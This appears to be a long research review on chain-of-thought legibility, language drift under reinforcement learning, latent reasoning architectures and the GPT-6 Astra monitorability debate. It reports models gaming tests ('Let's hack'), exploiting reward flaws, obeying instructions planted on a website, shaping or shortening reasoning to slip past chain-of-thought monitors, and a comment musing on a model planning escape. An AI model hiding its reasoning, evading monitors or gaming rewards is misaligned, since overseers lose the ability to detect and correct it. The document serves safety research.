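Measuring drift in this direction has odd consequences. If a model writes "therefore" only half the time at a point where people always write it, that adds only about 0.69 nats, whether the model writes "lantern" or anything else the other half of the time. But if a model always gave the same clear explanation where people would vary theirs, its drift would be infinite, because it would never write the other versions. The definition counts a loss of variety as drift even when every sentence remains readable, and sharpening a model usually reduces its variety.

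### Three theorems

The theorems describe training very generally, without specifying an algorithm, a step size or a KL penalty. An RLVR run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. A supervised fine-tuning run is any sequence whose average error in predicting the example texts, measured as cross-entropy, never rises. The proofs also assume that people, the example texts and every model in a run give each possible text at least some tiny probability.

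The first theorem says that drift under RLVR has no upper limit. For any starting model and any set of problems,

sup LD(πₙ) = ∞

where πₙ is the last model in a run and sup is the smallest value that no run exceeds. The proof imagines a model that always writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Mixing the starting model with more and more of this one never lowers the reward, because the answers only get better. Meanwhile the probability of everything else, including all normal reasoning, shrinks towards zero, and drift grows without limit.

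The theorem shows only that the reward permits drift, not whether a real algorithm would ever take such a path. The hypothetical model also has to start writing gibberish and giving perfect answers at the same time. Infinite drift is less dramatic than it sounds, too. A mixture that wrote gibberish in 99 percent of its attempts would have drifted by at most 4.6 nats more than the starting model. Drifting much further would require removing nearly all the remaining normal text, which would make no difference to a reader who already couldn't follow the reasoning.

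The second theorem says that supervised fine-tuning does have a limit. For any starting model and any source of example texts, there is a finite number γ such that

sup LD(πₙ) ≤ γ

The idea of the proof is that a model whose error never rises must give more than a negligible probability to any text the examples might contain. Since the examples might contain anything a person could write, even rare texts, the model can't abandon human writing completely.

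But γ can be enormous. Its formula in the proof includes the largest ratio, over all possible texts, of the probability that people would write a text to its probability in the examples. If that ratio is a million for even one text, γ is at least about a million nats. By comparison, a model that replaced each of 10,000 ordinary words in a row with an odd one 99 percent of the time would have drifted by only about 46,000 nats. Fine-tuning on strange text also teaches a model to write strange text. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular fine-tuned model may drift further than one trained with RLVR on the same task.

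Their third theorem has the most worrying implication, that limiting drift also limits reward. For every amount of drift ε, there is a larger amount δ such that

best reward with LD ≤ δ > best reward with LD ≤ ε

A perfect model, which always gives the most probable correct answer, has infinite drift because people sometimes give answers it never gives. Any model with finite drift must therefore be imperfect, and mixing in a little of the perfect model will raise its reward. If the imperfect model was already the best within its drift limit, the mixture must exceed that limit.

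This argument concerns only the answers. Suppose people and a model write exactly the same chains of thought, but people then give the right one of two possible answers half the time, while the model gives it 99 percent of the time. The model's drift is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.01), or about 1.6 nats. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent without changing the reasoning would increase the drift to about 2.8 nats. If the definition covered only the chain of thought, the theorem would be false, because a model could copy human reasoning exactly and still give the best answer every time.

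Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection. They argue that when people usually get a problem wrong, most human reasoning about it leads to a wrong answer. If a model writes the same reasoning and then gives the right answer, the reasoning must have come to mean something different from what it means to people. That could happen, and it would be a serious problem for a monitor. But the model might also ignore its written reasoning and work out the answer in its activations. The words would then be irrelevant to the answer, but they wouldn't have a new meaning.

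A model can also succeed by writing good human reasoning more often. If people find a valid derivation once in 100 attempts and a model writes it 99 times in 100, the model has drifted by about 4.5 nats under the definition, even though a person could follow every line. A hard proof can be written in ordinary mathematical English even if hardly anyone could have found it.

So the theorem doesn't establish that keeping reasoning readable reduces accuracy. Sullivan and Koller offer no experiment on this and acknowledge that they haven't shown how steeply reward depends on drift. DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language slightly reduced its performance, which fits their view. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a contrary case where a similar reward restored the intended language without reducing accuracy.

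### An experiment on small models

The theorems don't establish when drift happens, but Sullivan and Koller have a hypothesis. If a base model can already solve a task occasionally, they expect reinforcement learning to strengthen its existing behaviour and leave its language mostly unchanged, as *RL's Razor* would suggest. If the task is new, the model has to discover new behaviour, and it may start using words in new ways as a side effect because nothing in the reward discourages it.

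Sullivan and Koller tested this on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, using base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Even school arithmetic can be difficult for models this weak, so it stands in for the hard tasks that larger models face. They trained each model with RLVR and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning on the worked solutions that come with the problems. They did five runs of each kind for each model, 30 in total.

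The untrained models' failure to stop after answering a question helped show how new the task was. They went on to invent and answer more questions. The reward depended only on the last answer, so a model could score badly even if its first answer was right. Qwen's first answer was right on 41 percent of problems, and its last answer was right on another 20 percent. Much of its improvement could therefore come from learning to stop, which is sharpening. Llama and Gemma had few correct answers to recover this way.

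To measure legibility, the researchers cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90 percent of the way through. Three other small models read each fragment, without the question, and guessed the original model's final answer. A guess succeeded if it matched that answer, whether or not the answer was correct. In a second test, called self-legibility, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same training method.

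The table gives accuracy for the best version from each run. The two right-hand columns compare versions with roughly equal accuracy, and a negative number means readers did worse on the RLVR text than on the fine-tuned text. Each number in these two columns is the area between two curves, so only its sign and relative size are meaningful here.

| Model | Accuracy before training, first or last answer | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Gap for outside readers | Gap for sibling runs |
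|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

The results fit the hypothesis. RLVR made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow than fine-tuning did, and made almost no difference for Qwen. The gap was larger for Llama than for Gemma, which Sullivan and Koller attribute to Gemma solving too few problems to learn much.

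Most of the RLVR text is clumsy but ordinary English, far from o3's "marinade", with some quantities wrongly labelled. In one problem, a man takes his dog to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30 percent discount. The fine-tuned Llama works out the discount and subtracts it. The RLVR version writes "The total cost of the dog is $100", confusing the dog with the grooming, but still arrives at $70. Another RLVR sample has "2 - 25 = 23" instead of 25 - 2 = 23. A Gemma model doubles one girl's 50 friends to 100 for no reason, adds 20, and gets the correct total of 120. Mislabelling makes the reasoning harder to follow, though it may show poor arithmetic as much as a changed language.

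### Separate runs that read each other poorly

The self-legibility result matters more for monitoring than the theorems do, though it has attracted less attention. For Llama and Gemma, the sibling runs did worse than the fine-tuned siblings at understanding one another. They should have done well if every run had drifted in the same direction. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run developed its own way of using words, so a model trained on the same data may be a poor monitor.

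A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the fine-tuned runs all learned to imitate the same human solutions, so they write alike and can predict one another's next steps. The RLVR runs had no shared text to imitate beyond the two worked examples in the prompt. They could differ in layout, step order or how much they repeat the question, even if every word kept its meaning.

The readers' skill matters too. For every model, the siblings from the more accurate training method read one another better, and a model that is better at arithmetic will be better at finishing another model's sum. Comparing versions of equal accuracy reduces this problem, and the gaps remain. But the test used only siblings as readers, so it lacks the decisive comparison. A run that has developed its own language should predict the end of its own reasoning much better than its equally skilled siblings can.

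### How much the experiment shows

The biggest weakness is the comparison group. The fine-tuned models trained on human-written reasoning, which pushed them towards a style that is easy to follow. Sullivan and Koller scored only trained models for legibility, so the gap could have arisen because fine-tuning made Llama's reasoning clearer while RLVR left it unchanged. Scoring the base models would show whether RLVR moved them away from human language at all.

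The outside readers had 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and models of similar size struggle with these problems even when they can see the question. A small reader may fail because a fragment ends before the last calculation, or because the calculation is too hard for it. Wordy reasoning that repeats the question has less information in its first half, so it will score lower than terse reasoning even if both use words normally. A much stronger reader would help separate these effects.

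The task also may not have been new to Llama and Gemma. If every problem were equally hard, a model with an 8 percent chance of solving one in a single attempt would have a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. The problems vary in difficulty, but by the pass@k standard that other researchers use, Llama's rise to 23 percent could easily be sharpening of an ability it already had. The task was familiar to only one of the three models, Qwen, which also differs from the others in its pretraining data and size. A fairer test would train one model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

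Sullivan and Koller checked that the models were using their reasoning. Replacing a chain of thought with one of similar length from another problem sharply reduced the probability of the original answer, which rules out the possibility that the text was only filler. But the replacement also contained the wrong numbers, so the check doesn't show that the choice of words mattered. They acknowledge that they used one dataset and that their models' drift is much milder than the illegible passages from GPT-5. They plan to add more datasets and test the third theorem.

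Other findings still give their hypothesis some support. Harder problems triggered switches to English in *Cross-lingual Collapse*, and Mythos 5's reasoning broke down in a few unusual environments. But difficulty, long reasoning and unfamiliar tasks tend to occur together, so these findings don't establish that novelty is the cause.

### Is drift the default?

*The unintelligibility is ours* expresses doubt that drift is likely when a developer rewards right answers and leaves the wording alone. It argues that a model's style comes mainly from midtraining, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which developers train on selected material, often including an older model's reasoning. A new model would then inherit any odd vocabulary in that material. The author suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's reasoning. If so, their shared vocabulary should count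 as one case of drift rather than several.

The author also regards o3's repetitive language as a weakness, and thinks better training would remove it and improve performance. A commenter who sees o3 as the outlier adds that several of the readable models are more capable than o3, and that some probably received much more reinforcement learning. If o3's language came from a lack of care in training, another developer using a simple recipe should have ended up with something similar. DeepSeek used a simple recipe for R1-Zero, and the commenter recalls its reasoning as much more readable than o3's.

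A researcher who worked on the o3 study replies in the same discussion that models with readable reasoning are weak evidence, because training may have been applied to the reasoning itself, as it was for R1 and Claude. Later Claude models may also have started from the reasoning of earlier ones. Outsiders don't know what Google and xAI did to the reasoning of Gemini and Grok, so the researcher would not count those models as evidence either way. The gibberish that Meta had to filter out came from an unrelated family of models, which makes it harder to dismiss drift as peculiar to OpenAI.

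The researcher claims only that words will change meaning under outcome-based training unless a developer intervenes, not that models will invent a whole new language or repeat "marinade" endlessly. Preventing the change might well take little effort. Even this modest drift would matter for a monitor that reads "scoreboard" literally.

The commenter objects that this position is hard to refute, because an unreadable model counts as evidence for it and a readable one can always be explained by some hidden countermeasure. Training on the reasoning also doesn't always make it clearer. For example, o3's reasoning contained loops after safety training. The commenter suggests that a good starting point may be enough to keep reasoning readable, if a model that already reasons in clear English tends to keep doing so under reinforcement learning.

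R1-Zero is probably the best public test of how reinforcement learning affects the language of reasoning by default, because DeepSeek described its training in detail and rewarded nothing about the wording beyond the required format. The model's poor readability supports the view that some drift is normal when nothing prevents it, but doesn't suggest that every model would develop a vocabulary like o3's. Commercial models with readable reasoning can't settle the question as long as their developers don't disclose how they trained that reasoning.

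## Could models reason without words?

Every language model does some reasoning in its activations without writing it down. Researchers have built models that do much more of this, hoping to save computing power and perhaps avoid the limits of language, but nobody can read this unwritten reasoning.

### How much a token leaves out

A model writes a token by reducing the vector from its final layer, often thousands of numbers long, to one choice from a fixed list. If the list has 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A vector of 8,192 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 131,072 bits, nearly 8,000 times as much. Feeding the vector back in place of the token would seem to preserve much more information.

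The comparison overstates the gain, because an ordinary transformer keeps its vectors after each token and can use them on later passes. The token is a bottleneck only for results that must get from a high layer back to a low one. Many of the vector's bits are also noise or repetition, and later layers can use only the information they have been trained to use. A model can also pass on more than 16.6 bits by writing more tokens.

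Many problems need a lot of steps but very little memory. Five cups can stand in 120 orders, so a model tracking them through a long list of swaps has to carry less than seven bits from each step to the next, and one token can hold more than that. A vector should help more when a model is keeping several half-finished possibilities open, which would take many words to write out.

Tokens are also easier to train with. In pretraining, the whole text is available from the start, so a transformer can process every position in a document at once. If each position needed a hidden state from the one before, the model would have to process them in order. Models can also learn by imitating the many solutions people have written down, but no one has a similar collection of good hidden states. Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts at the same question, which random choices between tokens provide.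 A hidden state fed straight back is the same every time unless designers add randomness.

Companies still have reasons to try. The parallel processing matters less as reinforcement learning takes up more of training, because a model has to generate its attempts one token at a time anyway. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports that in some studies, models that reuse their layers matched standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. Unwritten reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy.

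### Coconut: a hidden state in place of a token

Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced a method called Coconut at Meta in 2024. After reading a question, an ordinary model turns the top layer's vector into a token, then looks up that token's own vector to start the next pass. Coconut skips both operations and uses the top layer's vector directly as the next input. After a set number of these hidden steps, a marker switches the model back to writing text.

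Hao and colleagues trained the model in stages. They started with written solutions, replaced the first written step with hidden states, then the first two, and continued until no written steps were left. At each stage, they scored the model only on the remaining text. Because the hidden steps involve no choice between tokens, the training algorithm could trace an error in the text back through all of them and adjust the weights.

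The Coconut experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On the GSM8K word problems, Coconut scored 34.1 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for written reasoning and 16.5 percent for answering immediately. On logic puzzles that require searching through a web of relations, Coconut scored 97.0 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for written reasoning. That fits the idea that vectors are good at keeping possibilities open, but GPT-2 is so weak that neither result is much evidence about large models.

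### Recurrent depth: the same layers again

A model with recurrent depth still produces tokens, but it runs some of its layers repeatedly before each one. Jonas Geiping and colleagues described such a model in 2025, with eight layers in three groups. The first two layers turn the tokens into vectors. The middle four process those vectors, and their output goes back into the same four layers, together with the original vectors so that the question isn't lost. After the last loop, the final two layers produce the probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, the computation passes through 132 layers, though the model stores the weights of only eight.

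Training varied the number of loops at random, so a user could later choose more loops for a harder problem. On some reasoning tests, the 3.5-billion-parameter model kept improving with more loops, up to about the computation that a 50-billion-parameter model would use.

This design loops before every token and can still write a chain of thought, though it may need a shorter one. Kahn describes the final answer as the only natural-language output of a looped model, but that doesn't apply here.

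### Serial depth

Whether a model can solve the cups problem depends on how many operations it can carry out one after another. A wider layer does more calculations at the same time, but only a later layer, or another loop, can build on their results. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Google DeepMind, therefore proposes measuring the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through anything readable. In an ordinary transformer, each written token ends one such path and starts another.

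Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of values in each vector, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because most of the work is adding long lists of numbers. A computer that splits the list into pairs and adds all the pairs at once in each round needs only ten rounds to add 1,024 numbers.

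Applying the formula to an invented model with 100 layers shows how little most changes matter:

| Version of the model | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| 100 layers, 8,192 values per vector, 131,072 tokens of text | 8,600 |
| Twice as much text | 8,700 |
| Vectors twice as long | 9,000 |
| Half the layers run three times instead of once | 17,200 |
| Original model after writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 8,600 |
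| Original model after 1,000 hidden steps, as in Coconut | 8,600,000 |

Among downloadable models that reason in writing, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. They would be surprised if any company's private models had more than twice that. Developers have made models think longer mainly by having them write more, which doesn't change the depth. Looping can increase depth modestly or a lot, since two runs through 60 layers are about as deep as one run through 120. The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, could increase it enormously because it passes hidden states along the whole length of a text, alongside the ordinary tokens.

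The measure depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count an output as readable if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, designers have added no new kinds of output, and nobody has rebuilt or trained the model to treat the output as some other kind of data. Coconut's vectors fail this test, as do the invented tokens of "abstract chain of thought", another method from 2026. A chain of thought garbled during reinforcement learning deliberately still passes, because the measure is meant to separate latent reasoning from language drift and to be calculable before training starts.

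DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, drafts a block of text and then revises it repeatedly. Its measured depth depends heavily on whether the information it passes between revisions counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the depth at 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if this information counts as opaque, and 1.1 times if it counts as readable. The larger figure assumes 48 revisions, but the model normally makes 12 to 16.

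A model's depth also sets only an upper limit on how much it can reason without words. In 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues gradually removed the written steps from a model's training examples until it could solve more than half of GSM8K without any, even though its depth stayed the same. Sheffield and colleagues admit that their formula can also produce misleadingly high figures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure is high because of long sequences of trivial operations, which they regard as a flaw in the definition.

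### What ordinary models do without writing

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, measured unwritten reasoning in 13 models that had not been trained for it. Each model had to answer either immediately or, in some runs, after filler such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every problem, so it gave no information about the answer. The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

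| Model | Nested arithmetic | With filler | Four-digit multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

Even without filler, GPT-5.5 almost never failed on problems with five to seven nested operations. Its figures are less certain, though, because its provider doesn't let researchers insert the filler themselves.

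Filler can help a model even when it doesn't provide room to work on the problem. In one test on Qwen3-235B, accuracy at multiplication still rose when researchers blocked the filler tokens from attending to the question. The model can't have used those tokens to work on an answer, so they must have affected the network in some other way.

Another test measured whether a model could follow a rule without leaving any trace of checking it. Claude Opus 4.5 had to multiply two numbers but answer "N/A" if the product was odd. Filler raised its success on the odd products from 33.5 to 44.5 percent, and the model multiplied as accurately as before. The result is modest because the model could check the rule without multiplying, by seeing whether both numbers ended in an odd digit. With two harder rules, filler made no significant difference to Opus. The instructions also stated the rule, so the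 test doesn't show whether a model would choose to hide a goal.

Baherwani and colleagues had little success strengthening the effect. Reinforcement learning gave Qwen strong preferences for certain fillers, such as lists of colours and fruits, but produced no benefit that lasted at test time. Supervised fine-tuning also failed. They also tried to get Qwen to use hidden encoding, by reasoning about one question inside its written reasoning about another, but it exploited flaws in the reward instead.

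### Astra and half an hour of mathematics

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, can do far more without written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an estimate by the UK's AISI of Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics with no written reasoning. A time horizon is how long people take to solve the problems that a model solves half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra therefore has about an even chance of immediately answering a problem that would take a person half an hour, which doesn't mean that it can think silently for that long.

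AISI warns that contamination may have inflated the figure. Some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training data, so the model could have reproduced memorized answers instead of working them out. AISI also had little time for its tests.

A second estimate is similar but no more certain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on 37 sets of tasks and put its horizon between eight minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers had measured GPT-5.5's horizon at three minutes. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the sets, so too few tasks were hard enough to show the limit of its ability. On the short-answer tasks alone, the usual method gave 150 minutes. When the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, they got 19 minutes. The assumption is reasonable, but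 the result depends heavily on it.

The scores on individual tasks are easier to interpret:

| Task, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

Gains this broad can't all come from contamination of one set of mathematics problems, but they are very uneven. The separate horizons that the researchers could fit ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on a test of monitoring for sabotage. Filler helped Astra too, and its score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 points with 500 counted numbers.

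The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the low end of their new range is above seven minutes.

### The argument over Astra's design

On September 1, two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked Astra to recurrent depth. The claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). No leading company was known to have used the technique in a major model.

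Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Others were more worried about what might follow. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, as saying he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He worried that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence. Several experts told Kahn they feared the example would encourage other companies to go further.

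Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computational depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra is very different from a model that reasons through thousands of hidden steps, and it still has to write down its work on long problems. His reply addressed the worst fears but left many questions unanswered.

Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. He and other OpenAI researchers complained that The Information had caused undue alarm, and according to Kahn, they said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputed the story and said it hadn't intended for Astra to write out its reasoning less often. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI objected to the story's implications and not to the claim that Astra uses loops,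 but the company hasn't publicly described the design.

GPT-4 is also an awkward baseline, because it dates from 2023 and OpenAI hasn't published its depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100 in some unit and Astra's immediate predecessor had a depth of 70, an Astra with a depth of 200 would be within Pachocki's limit but nearly three times as deep as its predecessor. Astra could also be no deeper than its predecessor.

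The most important disagreement is over what caused the jump in unwritten reasoning. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes the declining reliability of chain-of-thought monitoring partly to better pretraining, which makes models much smarter even when they write nothing. He also mentions models' growing ability to manipulate their own reasoning and the mixing of that reasoning with supervised communication, but he doesn't list architecture. OpenAI's later study of monitorability supports him on pretraining, because it linked unwritten reasoning to better text prediction.

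Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think greater depth could have contributed significantly. Astra improved greatly at following chains of lookups, a task that extra layers should help with. But better pretraining could also have taught the model to use its layers more fully. Doubling or tripling the depth also wouldn't obviously turn three or four minutes into thirty, although nobody knows how depth and these times are related. OpenAI could make the cause clearer by publishing the depths of Sol and Astra, or by training two otherwise identical models with and without the loops.

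### Why this is a different danger from language drift

Korbak (2025), in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, lists drift away from legible English and a shift to latent reasoning as separate threats. A model that depends on drifted text still passes its intermediate results through that text, so a researcher can paraphrase the text and see whether the model can continue its reasoning. This test is harder to apply to latent reasoning because hidden states have no familiar meaning to start from.

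Training also shapes words and hidden states differently. Reinforcement learning can push a word away from its usual sense, but it mostly explores text that a model pretrained on human writing might produce. Coconut's training adjusts the hidden states directly to make them more useful to the next step. Sheffield and colleagues argue that such changes needn't correspond to anything a person could understand. They expect chains of thought to be easier to keep legible if depth stays low.

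A fixed depth limits how much a model can work out before it has to write something. People disagree about how reassuring this is at Astra's level. One commenter under *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* points out that even four minutes is long enough for a person to wonder about escaping and to think of harmless-looking ways to explore the idea. Another replies that 15 to 60 minutes is too short to plan an ambitious research project or evade a good monitor, provided that companies are competent. Both assume that performance on mathematics is a guide to planning ability, which it may not be. Recurrence that runs through a whole text would remove the limit.

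Developers also have more warning of a change in architecture than of drift, because they can calculate a model's depth from its design before training, but discover drift only by reading what the model writes. But if Pachocki is right about pretraining, keeping the depth low won't stop unwritten reasoning from growing. A model can also have both problems. AISI found Astra's written reasoning generally understandable, but more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, with more unclear phrases.

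## Is the written reasoning still useful for monitoring?

A model's chain of thought still reveals things that its actions don't, but monitoring it works less well than it did in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often writes too little reasoning for a monitor to judge, and it can control what it writes far better than its predecessors could. Odd vocabulary seems to explain only a small part of the decline.

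### The case for reading chains of thought

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues described readable reasoning as a valuable but fragile opportunity for AI safety. They gave two reasons why a monitor might learn something from it. On hard tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down because it can't do enough reasoning in its activations alone. On easier tasks, it may still do so out of habit. Habit is the weaker safeguard because a model could drop it if it had a reason to hide something.

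Models were often frank in their reasoning at the time. Some wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and one wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Chains of thought also helped researchers find faulty tests, such as those a model failed because of a bug in its tools. Korbak and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this frankness came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much came from habit.

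Even when a model has to reason in writing, it may leave out the part a monitor needs to see. A model planning to sabotage a program could write pages of useful notes on how the program works, then choose where to put the flaw without writing anything about it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, and also thought that some dangerous actions might take very little reasoning.

They expected that monitorability could decline in four ways. More reinforcement learning could make the language drift, developers could start rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself, training on final answers could change the reasoning indirectly, and new architectures could let models think without words. They separately listed two limitations: fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models improved, and a model aware of being monitored might hide its thoughts. These limitations describe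 Astra better than the warning about drift.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results and use them in decisions, such as returning to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability fell during training. OpenAI now publishes detailed results, which is one reason so much of the evidence is about its models.

### How researchers score monitorability

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate (the share of real cases it catches) by its true negative rate (the share of innocent cases it clears). A monitor with rates of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its true negative rate is zero.

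The more common F1 score combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, so it depends on how often the model misbehaves. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99 percent of runs with misbehavior and 99 percent of runs without it. If half the runs contain misbehavior, its F1 is 0.99. If only one in 100 does, the same monitor's F1 falls to about 0.66. The product of the true positive and true negative rates is 0.98 in both cases, so it is a fairer way to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

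But the product is a poor guide to how many false alarms a monitor will raise in practice. If the monitor with a score of 0.72 checks 100,000 runs, and the model misbehaves in 100 of them, the monitor will catch 90 of those and also flag 19,980 runs in which the model did nothing wrong. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor like this can still be useful where little is lost by discarding a suspicious action and having the model try again.

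To calculate either rate, researchers have to know what the model really did. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and measure whether the model's answers shift. The monitor then has to detect the hint's influence. The researchers tell it that the model saw the hint even when it didn't, so that only the model's output can give the difference away.
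- **Process tests** use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem. The monitor has to find evidence that the model used one of them.
- **Outcome-property tests** check something about the result. If a programming task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor looks for signs of this.

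These tests take language drift into account without measuring it separately. Strange wording lowers the score only if it hides information the monitor needs to work out what the model is doing. In one published example, a model appears to use the Chinese remainder theorem but writes so confusingly that the monitor can't confirm it.

### The evidence before Astra

The first large set of results, published by Guan and colleagues in December 2025, was fairly encouraging. Most models they tested were monitorable, though not perfectly. A monitor given only the chain of thought did much better than one given only the model's actions and final answer, and one given all three generally did best. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

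They also found that reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability at the scale of the leading models of the time. This is the most direct evidence against the fear that outcome-based training would soon make reasoning useless to monitors. The models' wording may still have changed, but any change did little harm to the monitor's judgments.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (February 2026) found that RLVR could improve monitorability under some conditions. It also examined whether the effect carried over to tasks outside the training data and how it related to reasoning ability.

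However, Guan and colleagues also found that monitorability was generally quite low when a monitor had access only to actions or short chains of thought. They suggested that a developer could replace a model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer, which would be nearly as capable and much easier to monitor but would need more computing power. Asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning about them also improved monitorability.

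In March 2026, OpenAI studied a different risk, that models might learn to change their reasoning when they know someone is reading it. Its test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters, adding a certain word to every sentence or avoiding certain keywords.

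Most of the models rarely followed the instructions in their reasoning. Greverse, a website that summarised the results, gives success rates of 0.1 percent for DeepSeek R1, 0.2 percent for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate was 61.9 percent when the instructions applied to its answer instead, so it was able to follow them there. Telling models that they were being monitored raised the rates by at most four percentage points.

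Not every model had low control, though. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of forum posts, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because CoT-Control didn't exist yet. Gemini models in general, including weaker ones, score higher than OpenAI's.

### Astra's control over its reasoning

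OpenAI's own models caught up quickly. The table shows how often three of them followed instructions about their reasoning in tests by OpenAI and AISI. Both sets of results come from OpenAI's system card for Astra.

| Model | OpenAI's test, 750 to 1,250 tokens of reasoning | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 93% |

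OpenAI compares chains of thought of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. Astra tends to write less than its predecessors, so an overall average would have exaggerated its advantage. The ranking is the same in both tests, but the same model gets different percentages in each, which shows that the percentages depend heavily on the instructions and the length of the reasoning.

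In one example, the models had to solve a physics problem while alternating between capital and lowercase letters in their reasoning. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain of thought discussing whether to follow this instruction, then did not follow it. Sol switched to a nearly wordless calculation. Astra wrote a short derivation with every letter in the required case. All three got the right answer.

A derivation written in alternating capitals is still readable. A more worrying example is Astra's response when it was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly, presumably because it could recall the answer without reasoning. Answering without written reasoning would be much harder on a problem that takes pages of working, and AISI found that Astra's control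 over its reasoning weakened considerably over longer stretches.

A high score on CoT-Control therefore shows that a model could shape its reasoning to mislead a monitor, not that it does. In one test, though, OpenAI asked Astra to carry out attacks, and Astra wrote much less when OpenAI merely mentioned a monitor that read only the chain of thought. That monitor then caught fewer of the attacks, while a monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught them all. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could evade some monitors when told to, mainly on tasks that needed little reasoning, and that OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden encoding.

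### Why Astra scores lower in ordinary tests

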